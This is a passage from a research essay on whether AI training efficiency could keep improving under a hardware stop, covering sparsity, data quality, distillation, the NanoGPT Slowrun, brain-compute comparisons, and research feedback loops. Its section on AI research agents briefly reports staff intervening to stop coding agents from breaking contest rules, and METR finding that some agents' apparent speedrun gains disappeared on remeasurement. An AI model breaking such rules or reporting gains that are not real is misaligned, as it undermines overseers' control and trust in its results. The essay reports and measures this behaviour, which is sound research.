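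The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in operations. Each of the 128 experts receives only about 5% of the tokens, so the chip does less work for each weight it reads from memory. With 16-bit numbers, an expert needs about 333 tokens at once to keep the example chip busy, so the layer needs a batch of at least 7,000 tokens. Tokens may also have to travel to the chip that holds their expert.

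Frontier developers already use mixture-of-experts models, so they already have much of the gain over dense models. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and Kimi K2 has 384 experts. Developers could make their models sparser still, but doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the memory needed, and on a fixed stock of chips that memory would have to be taken from other uses. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* argues that mixture-of-experts models can still be memory efficient if developers choose the number of experts, the model size and the amount of training text together.

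## How much more could be learned from the same text

Besides using faster code and sparser networks, developers can reduce the compute needed for a given result by choosing or writing text that a model learns more from per token. Getting more out of a fixed body of text is a different aim, and it usually takes extra compute. Researchers call both "data efficiency", but the first is much more useful to a developer who can't get more chips.

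### Better text

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, which performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, even though their networks and training setups are practically the same. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

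Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that organise this work, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies.

Millidge argues from experience and admits to giving no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison also mixes better text with more text. The essay proposes a cleaner test: training old and new model recipes on old and new text with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran nearly that experiment and found that newer text saved more compute than newer recipes. Across 49 combinations of recipe and text, adding one fixed effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that the two savings are mostly independent. Anson Ho concedes, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that "algorithmic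 progress" is probably a misnomer for savings that include better data.

A higher benchmark score may only mean that the new text resembles the test. The Pile, one of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment, mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. It is newer and larger than OpenWebText, the 2019 collection in the experiment, but training on it gave much worse results on their ten tests. Patel and Han weren't surprised, because most of the tests are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have given better results than OpenWebText on a test of law or medicine.

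Millidge accepts that Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts and internet spam, but says nobody needs a model to know about them. That is a fair answer for a company that wants a model for particular jobs, though the saving then applies to those jobs and not to text prediction in general. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a 2.8-fold gain per year, is based on loss on standard text collections, and exam-like training text shouldn't reduce that loss much. Millidge's argument therefore explains more of the higher estimates based on benchmark scores than of this one.

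Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 show how hard it is to separate the effect of text quality from the effect of how a developer uses the text. He estimates that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 model on about 100 billion tokens. He matched its score on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the smallest GPT-2 model he needed fewer than 10 billion, a tenfold reduction if OpenAI trained every size on the same amount.

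OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's training text, contains only about 9 billion tokens, so OpenAI probably trained on its text about ten times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for about four passes and then loses value. By that rule, OpenAI could have stopped after some 36 billion tokens and lost little. Most of the saving on the largest model could then come from repeating the text less. HellaSwag may also favour educational text.

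Companies could keep improving their training text during any kind of hardware stop, because people can write and check text without new chips. The companies would still need compute to generate synthetic text and to test which text helps. Millidge expects the easy improvements from data to slow down, and changes to networks and optimisers to contribute more.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

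Distillation uses a trained model, the teacher, to produce training material for another model, the student. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible token, which also shows which other tokens were plausible. The teacher can also write new text for the student to train on.

The saving looks largest if we ignore the teacher. A fuller count is

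gain = C_old / (C_student + C_teacher / n)

where C_old is the compute for reaching the same result without distillation and n is the number of students that share the teacher. The compute for running the teacher belongs in C_student. DistilBERT took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If we overlook its slightly lower capabilities, the gain without the teacher is 1/0.03, or about 33. With the teacher and one student, it is 1/1.03, which is a slight loss. Ten students sharing the teacher would bring the gain to 7.7, and a hundred would bring it to 25.

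If hardware stopped improving, companies could use today's models as teachers without counting the compute already spent on training them. But a developer who wanted to surpass the best of those models would have to count the cost of training a new, better teacher.

### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model given a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They asked because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute for pretraining grows fourfold. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text.

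The standard approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both helped at first, but then the models began to fit details of the training text that don't occur elsewhere (overfitting), and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with these methods was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then retuned weight decay, which discourages overfitting. The usual value is 0.1, but their largest models did best with 3.2, about 30 times as much. With the right weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, the loss kept falling as models grew:

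L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. With 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already below 0.04, so even a vastly larger model would gain little.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models got past that limit. Suppose two models give the correct next token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.3, which has a loss of 1.20. Such an ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result, but the benefit still comes from differences between the models. Their ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the 3.43 that the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size.

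| Recipe | Lowest loss | Saving in text at that loss | Largest saving measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best settings | 3.75 (measured) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29x | 2.09x |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17x | 3.75x |

The paper's headline figure, 5.17, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, taken from the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. Nobody has trained a model that reaches it. The 3.75 comes from a trained ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

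Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted L = A/D^α + E to each recipe, where L is the loss and D is the amount of text. Every recipe had an α between 0.23 and 0.24 and an E between 1.89 and 1.96. If α and E are the same for every recipe, a better recipe lowers only A, and the saving in text is the same at every scale. A 5.17-fold saving then requires A to fall by only about a third. Predicting that the saving persists at frontier scale means extending the curves about ten thousandfold, from 1.6 billion tokens to tens of trillions.

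Distilling an ensemble into a single model keeps most of the benefit. An ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss of 3.32, while the best single model of that size reached 3.57. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble write new text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the improvement, and running it takes an eighth of the compute needed to run the ensemble.

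Training the ensemble took a lot of compute, however. Their rule of thumb gives each ensemble member twice as many passes as a single model, which would be 32 instead of 16. Eight members would then make 256 passes, taking 16 times as much compute as the single model, not counting the compute needed to write text for the student. They also found that a single 300-million-parameter model could teach a new model of the same size to reach a loss of about 3.43, well below the teacher's. This takes far less compute than training eight teachers, but it still requires training a teacher as well as the student.

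Kim and colleagues found their largest saving on a narrower task. They continued training Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the whole collection with its makers' settings scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving comes from better settings, because a smaller batch size alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. A smaller batch size might also have helped the model trained on all 73 billion.

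### The Slowrun

In 2026 Q Labs, a research group, started the NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and as much time and compute as they like, and the lowest loss on new text wins. A result's score is how many times as much text a standard model would need to match it. Early entries reached about 2.4x. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported 10x with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totaling 18 billion parameters.

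The same group reached 12.9x in June with *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the separately trained models with many snapshots from a few long runs. Each run is divided into cycles of two passes over the text. The learning rate jumps at the start of each cycle, pushing the model away from its current solution, then falls so that the model settles into a new one. The snapshot at the end of each cycle joins the ensemble.

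Each snapshot also serves as the teacher for the next. After the first eight cycles, the training loss is

(1 − a) · L_text + a · T² · KL

L_text is mainly the ordinary loss on the text, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. T flattens both sets of probabilities, and a sets how much the teacher counts. The best settings were a = 0.45 and T = 1.2. Without this teaching, the final loss was 3.028 instead of 3.003. Finally, the researchers used about 132,000 tokens of held-out text to set each snapshot's weight. When they limited the ensemble to eight snapshots, only two were among the eight best individually, because the other six made up for mistakes that the best ones shared.

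These gains come from small differences in loss. The standard reference models' loss falls from 3.046 with a billion tokens to 3.003 with 1.2 billion, so an improvement of 0.043 is equivalent to a fifth more text. On three benchmarks the saving was even larger, averaging 16x. The benchmark figures are less exact, because the standard error on each test was 0.010 to 0.013 and the lead over the older ensemble averaged only 0.016.

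### Does the Slowrun save compute?

Multiplying 6ND by the number of passes gives the compute for these runs. One pass of a 1.8-billion-parameter model over 100 million tokens takes

6 × 1.8 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Ten times the data efficiency means matching a standard run on a billion tokens. If the standard model has the same size and sees each token once, the ratio of compute is simply

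compute ratio = number of passes × 100 million / tokens the standard model needs

The table applies this to results from Mandal and colleagues, using their reference losses to work out the savings in the first two rows.

| Method | Total passes | FLOP | Loss | Saving in text | Compute relative to a standard run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.802 | 2.3x | 0.4 |
| One model | 4 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.365 | 4.0x | 1.0 |
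| Eight separate models | 256 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.048 | 10x | 26 |
| Snapshots from two runs | 256 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.003 | 12x | 21 |
| Snapshots from five runs | 960 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.987 | 12.9x | 75 |

The 2.3x saving after a single pass reflects a better training recipe, and probably also a reference that nobody had tuned for so little text. It can't come from rereading or ensembles. Four passes roughly break even on compute, and everything after that takes more compute than reading new text would. Going from 10x to 12.9x multiplies the compute by 3.75.

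The true ratios are higher, partly because the models run ten of their 30 layers five times for each token, which amounts to 70 layers of work. The eight separate models did this for half of their training, and the snapshot models did it throughout. The reference models also have fewer than 1.8 billion parameters. A 20-layer nanochat model takes about 3.5 × 10⁹ operations per token, so training it on a billion tokens would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The eight models used about 80 times as much, even without counting the repeated layers.

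The newer method uses less compute than the older ensemble. It reached the same loss after about 56 passes instead of 256, a 4.6-fold reduction. This falls to roughly 2.6-fold after accounting for the repeated layers and the compute used to run the teacher. That would help a developer who had already decided to train on the same text many times.

The Slowrun therefore mostly uses more compute to need less text, and whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the number of chips keeps growing. If chips no longer improved but companies kept buying them, compute would still grow much faster than the supply of text, and these methods would let developers use the extra chips to train better models. If the total stock of chips stopped growing, the need for text would stop growing too. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 41 trillion tokens, and the next run of the same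 size would need no more. Using 26 times the compute to avoid needing new text would then not be worthwhile, except in subjects where good text is scarce.

If the rules capped single training runs, the value of ensembles would depend on how they defined a run. The five runs behind the best Slowrun result exchanged no information during training, so a regulator might count them separately. A company could then train several models just below the cap and average them. The Slowrun results suggest that this would be a poor substitute for a longer run. Training a single model for four passes instead of one reduced its loss by 0.437, but averaging four models trained for one pass each reduced the loss by only 0.115. Distilling the ensemble would add another run, which might also be subject to the cap.

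### The human learner

People learn language from far fewer words than any large model does. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million by the age of 20, or roughly 200 million tokens. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 7,000 times as many. Models in the Slowrun train on 100 million tokens, about half as many as this person takes in, and are far less capable than an adult.

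To compare compute, we have to estimate how many operations a brain performs, because nobody can count them directly. A common central guess is 10¹⁵ a second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this figure for a lifetime of learning. A large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 500 times as much, though this ratio changes enormously with the guess for the brain.

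| Brain operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Large training run relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 50 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

By the central estimate, a person uses about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per token of language, some 12,000 times as many as Chinchilla's training used. People may therefore be using more computation to learn from less text, as the Slowrun does, so the small amount of text they need isn't evidence that learning could take less compute. Their total computation is better evidence, because Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than the central estimate for a lifetime, and a typical adult can plan, learn a trade and handle new situations much better than Chinchilla can. If the estimate is about right, much better learning is possible with that amount of computation.

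One objection is that a newborn brain isn't a random network. Evolution shaped its structure and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years, and the count for a single lifetime leaves this out. But the genome is too small to hold much learned knowledge. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Evolution may mostly have provided a good design, which is also what researchers are looking for. In that case, the brain would show that an efficient learner can exist, but not that people could find one with the compute they have.

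People also learn from sight, sound, touch and their own actions, so 200 million tokens greatly understates how much data they receive. This weakens the comparison of text much more than the comparison of compute, because the count of brain operations already includes the processing of those senses.

The two learners don't reach the same result either. A large model can write in dozens of languages and recall facts from thousands of subjects, which no person can do. A fair comparison of their compute would require them to perform equally well, and no single test can establish that in general. The ratio of 500 could be too low for learning to run a household and far too high for learning the contents of an encyclopedia.

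A method as efficient as the brain might also be useless on existing hardware if its efficiency depends on how the brain works. The brain stores and processes information in the same place and keeps most of its cells inactive at any moment, whereas graphics processors are fast because they multiply large matrices.

### How far away the limits might be

Forethought uses the human comparison to estimate how far software could improve before reaching a physical limit. In March 2025, it assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, extrapolating from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is 100,000 times its estimate for a human lifetime. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, training could become at least that much more efficient.

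Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible improvements beyond the brain's efficiency. People spend little of their lives on focused study and could learn from much better material. Brains also have to satisfy biological constraints, and they evolved through a blind search. Some people learn far better than others with much the same kind of brain. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12, or a trillionfold gain.

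The first part of this sum is out of date. Measured from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap to the human figure is 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5, so the total falls to between about 7 and 13. If the brain's speed can be anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the range widens to between 5 and 15. The second part is even weaker, because it rests on interviews in which people guessed how large each improvement could be. Forethought describes the essay as a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

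Forethought's estimate for chips has a firmer basis because it relies on Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase a bit of information. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per operation and calculates that ordinary computing could reach 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. If chips stopped improving, this gain of six and a half orders of magnitude would not be available.

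Software has no comparable law, and Forethought deliberately ignores the human constraints on progress. Even at the 2.8-fold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take about 22 years. That estimate covers a period when researchers had more compute for experiments almost every year.

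## Whether discovery would continue without more compute

Researchers can't predict from theory which changes will save compute, so they have to train models to find out. In most years they have had more chips for this than the year before. If the stock of chips stopped growing, they might find new methods more slowly. But many useful ideas have taken little compute to test. More researchers, or AI systems that do research, might also make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully.

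Companies already use most of their research and development compute for experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other roughly 90% went into experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly produce a released model. If hardware stopped improving, a company would still have that compute to use every year. Discovery would therefore continue, though how much it would slow down is disputed.

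### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop a new method. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these were based on. For each one, he went back to the original paper, estimated the compute of every model trained for it and added up the results. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. Five of his examples are:

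| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Peak speed of the chips (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| The Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

These are small amounts by current standards. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Engineers can check such a method with a few training steps, though they may need many chips.

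Barnett then found that about half of the innovations each took no more total compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. A hardware stop would be far milder than either limit, since the leading companies would keep all the chips they have.

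However, half of the innovations may not account for half of the savings. The Transformer took little compute to develop, and in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction it brought by far the largest gain. The Chinchilla correction brought the second largest, but it took hundreds of training runs, and Chinchilla itself used several hundred times as much compute as GPT-2.

The estimates also leave out failed experiments, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the final paper. When djdumpling's team worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, they tried a couple of dozen ideas to find one that set a record. If that ratio were typical, finding an innovation would take more than 20 times as much compute as the successful experiment alone. Later tests at larger scale would add more. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Because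 researchers could have used compute more carefully, he doesn't treat the figures as a lower bound on how much they needed.

Experiments have also become larger. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used for each grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If this continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. One large training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses as much compute as 500 experiments of that size. But if the stock of chips were fixed and experiments kept growing at this rate, the number a company could run would fall about 100-fold in five years.

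That outcome depends on new ideas needing larger tests. Researchers may have run large tests only because they had the chips, and Barnett found that researchers with access to more hardware also used more compute in their papers. He expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas.

### Ideas that look bad in small tests

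Smaller experiments would favour some ideas over others. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate innovations that help at every scale from those that mainly help in large runs. In the second group, they estimate from published results a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture of experts and about 5-fold to 7-fold for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The innovations that help at every scale had smaller gains, about 1.7-fold each for rotary position signals and layer normalisation.

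They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. To calculate the gain from a method, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the method needed to reach the ordinary model's final loss. If the method never reached that loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss it did reach.

| Change to the ordinary model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
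|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which stores less about earlier tokens | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position signals | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models could keep improving even if compute stopped growing, but their experiment supports this only weakly. The gain from combining the three changes they call scale-invariant fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the changes weren't scale-invariant in this test. The reported gain for sparse attention on the larger model also looks wrong. The lowest loss with sparse attention was 3.418, well below the ordinary model's 3.542, so the gain should be above 1 by their definition.

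The results for the smaller model illustrate a risk of small-scale testing. A researcher who saw that sparse attention needed twice the compute would probably drop it, even if it saved compute in a large run. A company that could still run large experiments might test it again at a larger scale, but someone limited to eight chips might never discover the savings. The innovations rejected this way could include the most valuable ones.

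### Researchers and compute

Researchers and compute may be substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a company can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people to design better experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers achieve little because they have to wait for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

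Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for total research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much total effort grows if labour increases while compute stays fixed, with equal weights on compute and labour.

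| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There is a limit only if σ is below 1. If σ is just below 1, the limit is so high that it would hardly matter in practice.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' compute per employee rose proportionally more than that relative price fell. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

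They then assumed instead that an experiment is informative only if it is close in size to the largest training runs, or at least some fixed fraction of their size. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments, K/T, where T is the compute of a frontier training run. Because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, the price of one experiment rose, and did so faster than wages. Yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they had no good alternative. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

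Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, one per company per year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although the estimate went from above 1 to below 1.

Whitfill and Wu also had no data on experiment compute over time. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies it was nine times training compute. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the ratio stayed constant, but a change over time would. Because the assumption keeps K/T constant in the data, the second estimate can't show how companies behave when they run more or fewer frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could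 be "badly wrong".

The second estimate counts against the idea that a vast supply of AI researchers could speed up discovery on a fixed stock of chips. It gives less reason than people usually think to worry about progress without more chips. If useful experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest run, they would stop growing when the largest run did, and companies could run as many of them as before. If a cap applied only to single runs and companies kept buying chips, they could run more experiments each year.

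### Returns to research effort

Ideas may also get harder to find. Economists measure this by the returns to research effort:

returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the returns to effort are 1. Cunningham and colleagues use that value, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency growth and on staff and chips each growing about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI.

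With returns of 1, a company has to double its research effort to double efficiency. Suppose that both have been tripling each year and then effort stops growing. In the simplest version of the model, researchers keep adding the same absolute amount to efficiency each year, so after t years it has risen by a factor of

1 + t · ln 3 ≈ 1 + 1.1t

In this model, efficiency would rise by a factor of 6.5 after five years and 12 after ten. If it kept tripling every year, it would rise by a factor of 243 after five years. Discovery would continue in the model, but each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before.

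Whether returns are above or below 1 matters even more if AI systems do the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips might be able to run twice as many AI researchers. If returns are above 1, doubling the researchers would more than double efficiency, and progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. If returns are exactly 1, progress would continue at a constant percentage rate, and if they are below 1, it would slow down.

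But all of this requires AI labour to substitute for compute. If σ is exactly 1, labour provides only part of research effort, so returns have to be multiplied by labour's weight. Whitfill and colleagues use a weight of 0.67 for OpenAI, which lowers returns from 0.95 to 0.64. Progress on fixed chips would then slow down even if AI systems did all the work of human researchers. If σ is below 1, progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

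### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues predict how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In their main model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and experiment compute is the only input to discovery:

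rate of improvement in efficiency ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is efficiency, E is experiment compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the benefit of extra experiments. If training and experiment compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate of the time horizon would eventually fall to zero.

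They applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than the trend implies. The dates rest on a trend that ended in 2025, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

The model assumes that researchers can't make up for missing compute, so it can't show whether they could. Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of the model and found that, within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model requires. They acknowledge that other theoretical models could predict the same pattern.

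In an appendix, they add human researchers to the formula. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would reduce it by about 90%, mostly because training runs would be smaller rather than because discovery would be slower. Their figures imply that efficiency grows about 2.0-fold a year when OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year and its compute 3.3-fold. If staff grew at the same rate but compute stayed fixed, efficiency would improve about 1.35-fold a year, or 4.5-fold in five years.

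### AI agents that look for savings

AI systems can already do part of this research. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on the optimiser track of the NanoGPT speedrun for about two weeks. The agents ran about 10,000 training runs and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

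The agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips and 23.9 billion tokens, including cached tokens. At $3 per chip-hour, about what Karpathy paid for H100s, the chips alone would cost $42,000. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 500 times what Barnett counts for the original Transformer paper. That ratio is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their total includes failed runs.

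The agents also had human help. Staff at Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. While the agents worked, human contestants published better methods, which the agents built on. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect later suggested that the agents may have focused too much on existing entries.

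Some of the agents' mistakes wasted compute directly. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and so rejected methods that might have worked. They also rarely tried removing parts they had added. When Prime Intellect had them do this thoroughly, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of their final lead over the human record.

METR (2026) compared the cost of improving the main speedrun with agents and with people. Interviews with two experienced contestants suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. METR then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend on the same problem. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real savings. Even so, METR estimates that agents stop being cheaper than people at a budget between $0 and $3,000,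 because they run out of improvements they can find. The human estimate is very rough and covers only labour, while the agents' budget also covered experiments.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. If they made up 80%, making the agents free would reduce the total cost by only a fifth. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less compute, but if the stock of chips were fixed, the cost of experiments would matter more than the price of the agents.

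Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a much larger improvement: the speed-up its models achieve on a training-code task rose from 3x to 52x. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test of AI research runs on ordinary processors, so it uses hardly any of the compute that would be scarce after a hardware stop. The larger speed-up shows that models have become much better at optimising code. But if the whole gain came from doing the same calculation faster, the original code left almost the whole machine idle, like Leiserson and colleagues' Python program. Large training runs leave much less of their hardware idle, so the same skill could save far less there.

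### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. This happens if

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The first factor is 1, as above. They use 6.5 for the last factor, because the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product is therefore above 1 only if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

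The best available evidence on that effect is a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity benefit, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9% per point. The whole product is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so progress wouldn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect is growing as models improve.

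Feedback below the threshold would still help after hardware stopped improving. The table extends the earlier example, in which efficiency tripled each year until staff and compute stopped growing.

| Strength of the feedback | Efficiency gain after 5 years | Efficiency gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 68 |
| 1 | 243 | 59,000 |

These figures assume that the feedback stays equally strong, which is doubtful on fixed hardware. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and on a fixed stock of chips any further increase would take compute from other uses. If labour and compute are complements, extra AI labour would also become less useful as more was added.

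Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI might speed up some kinds of improvement much more than others. This would cause a spurt of progress that ends when, for example, code gets close to the chip's peak speed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents an economic model that separates two ways better AI could speed up research: the same chips could do more research work, and fewer tasks would need people. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show how much either would help if hardware stopped improving.

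Progress could also stall if better methods need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) · T

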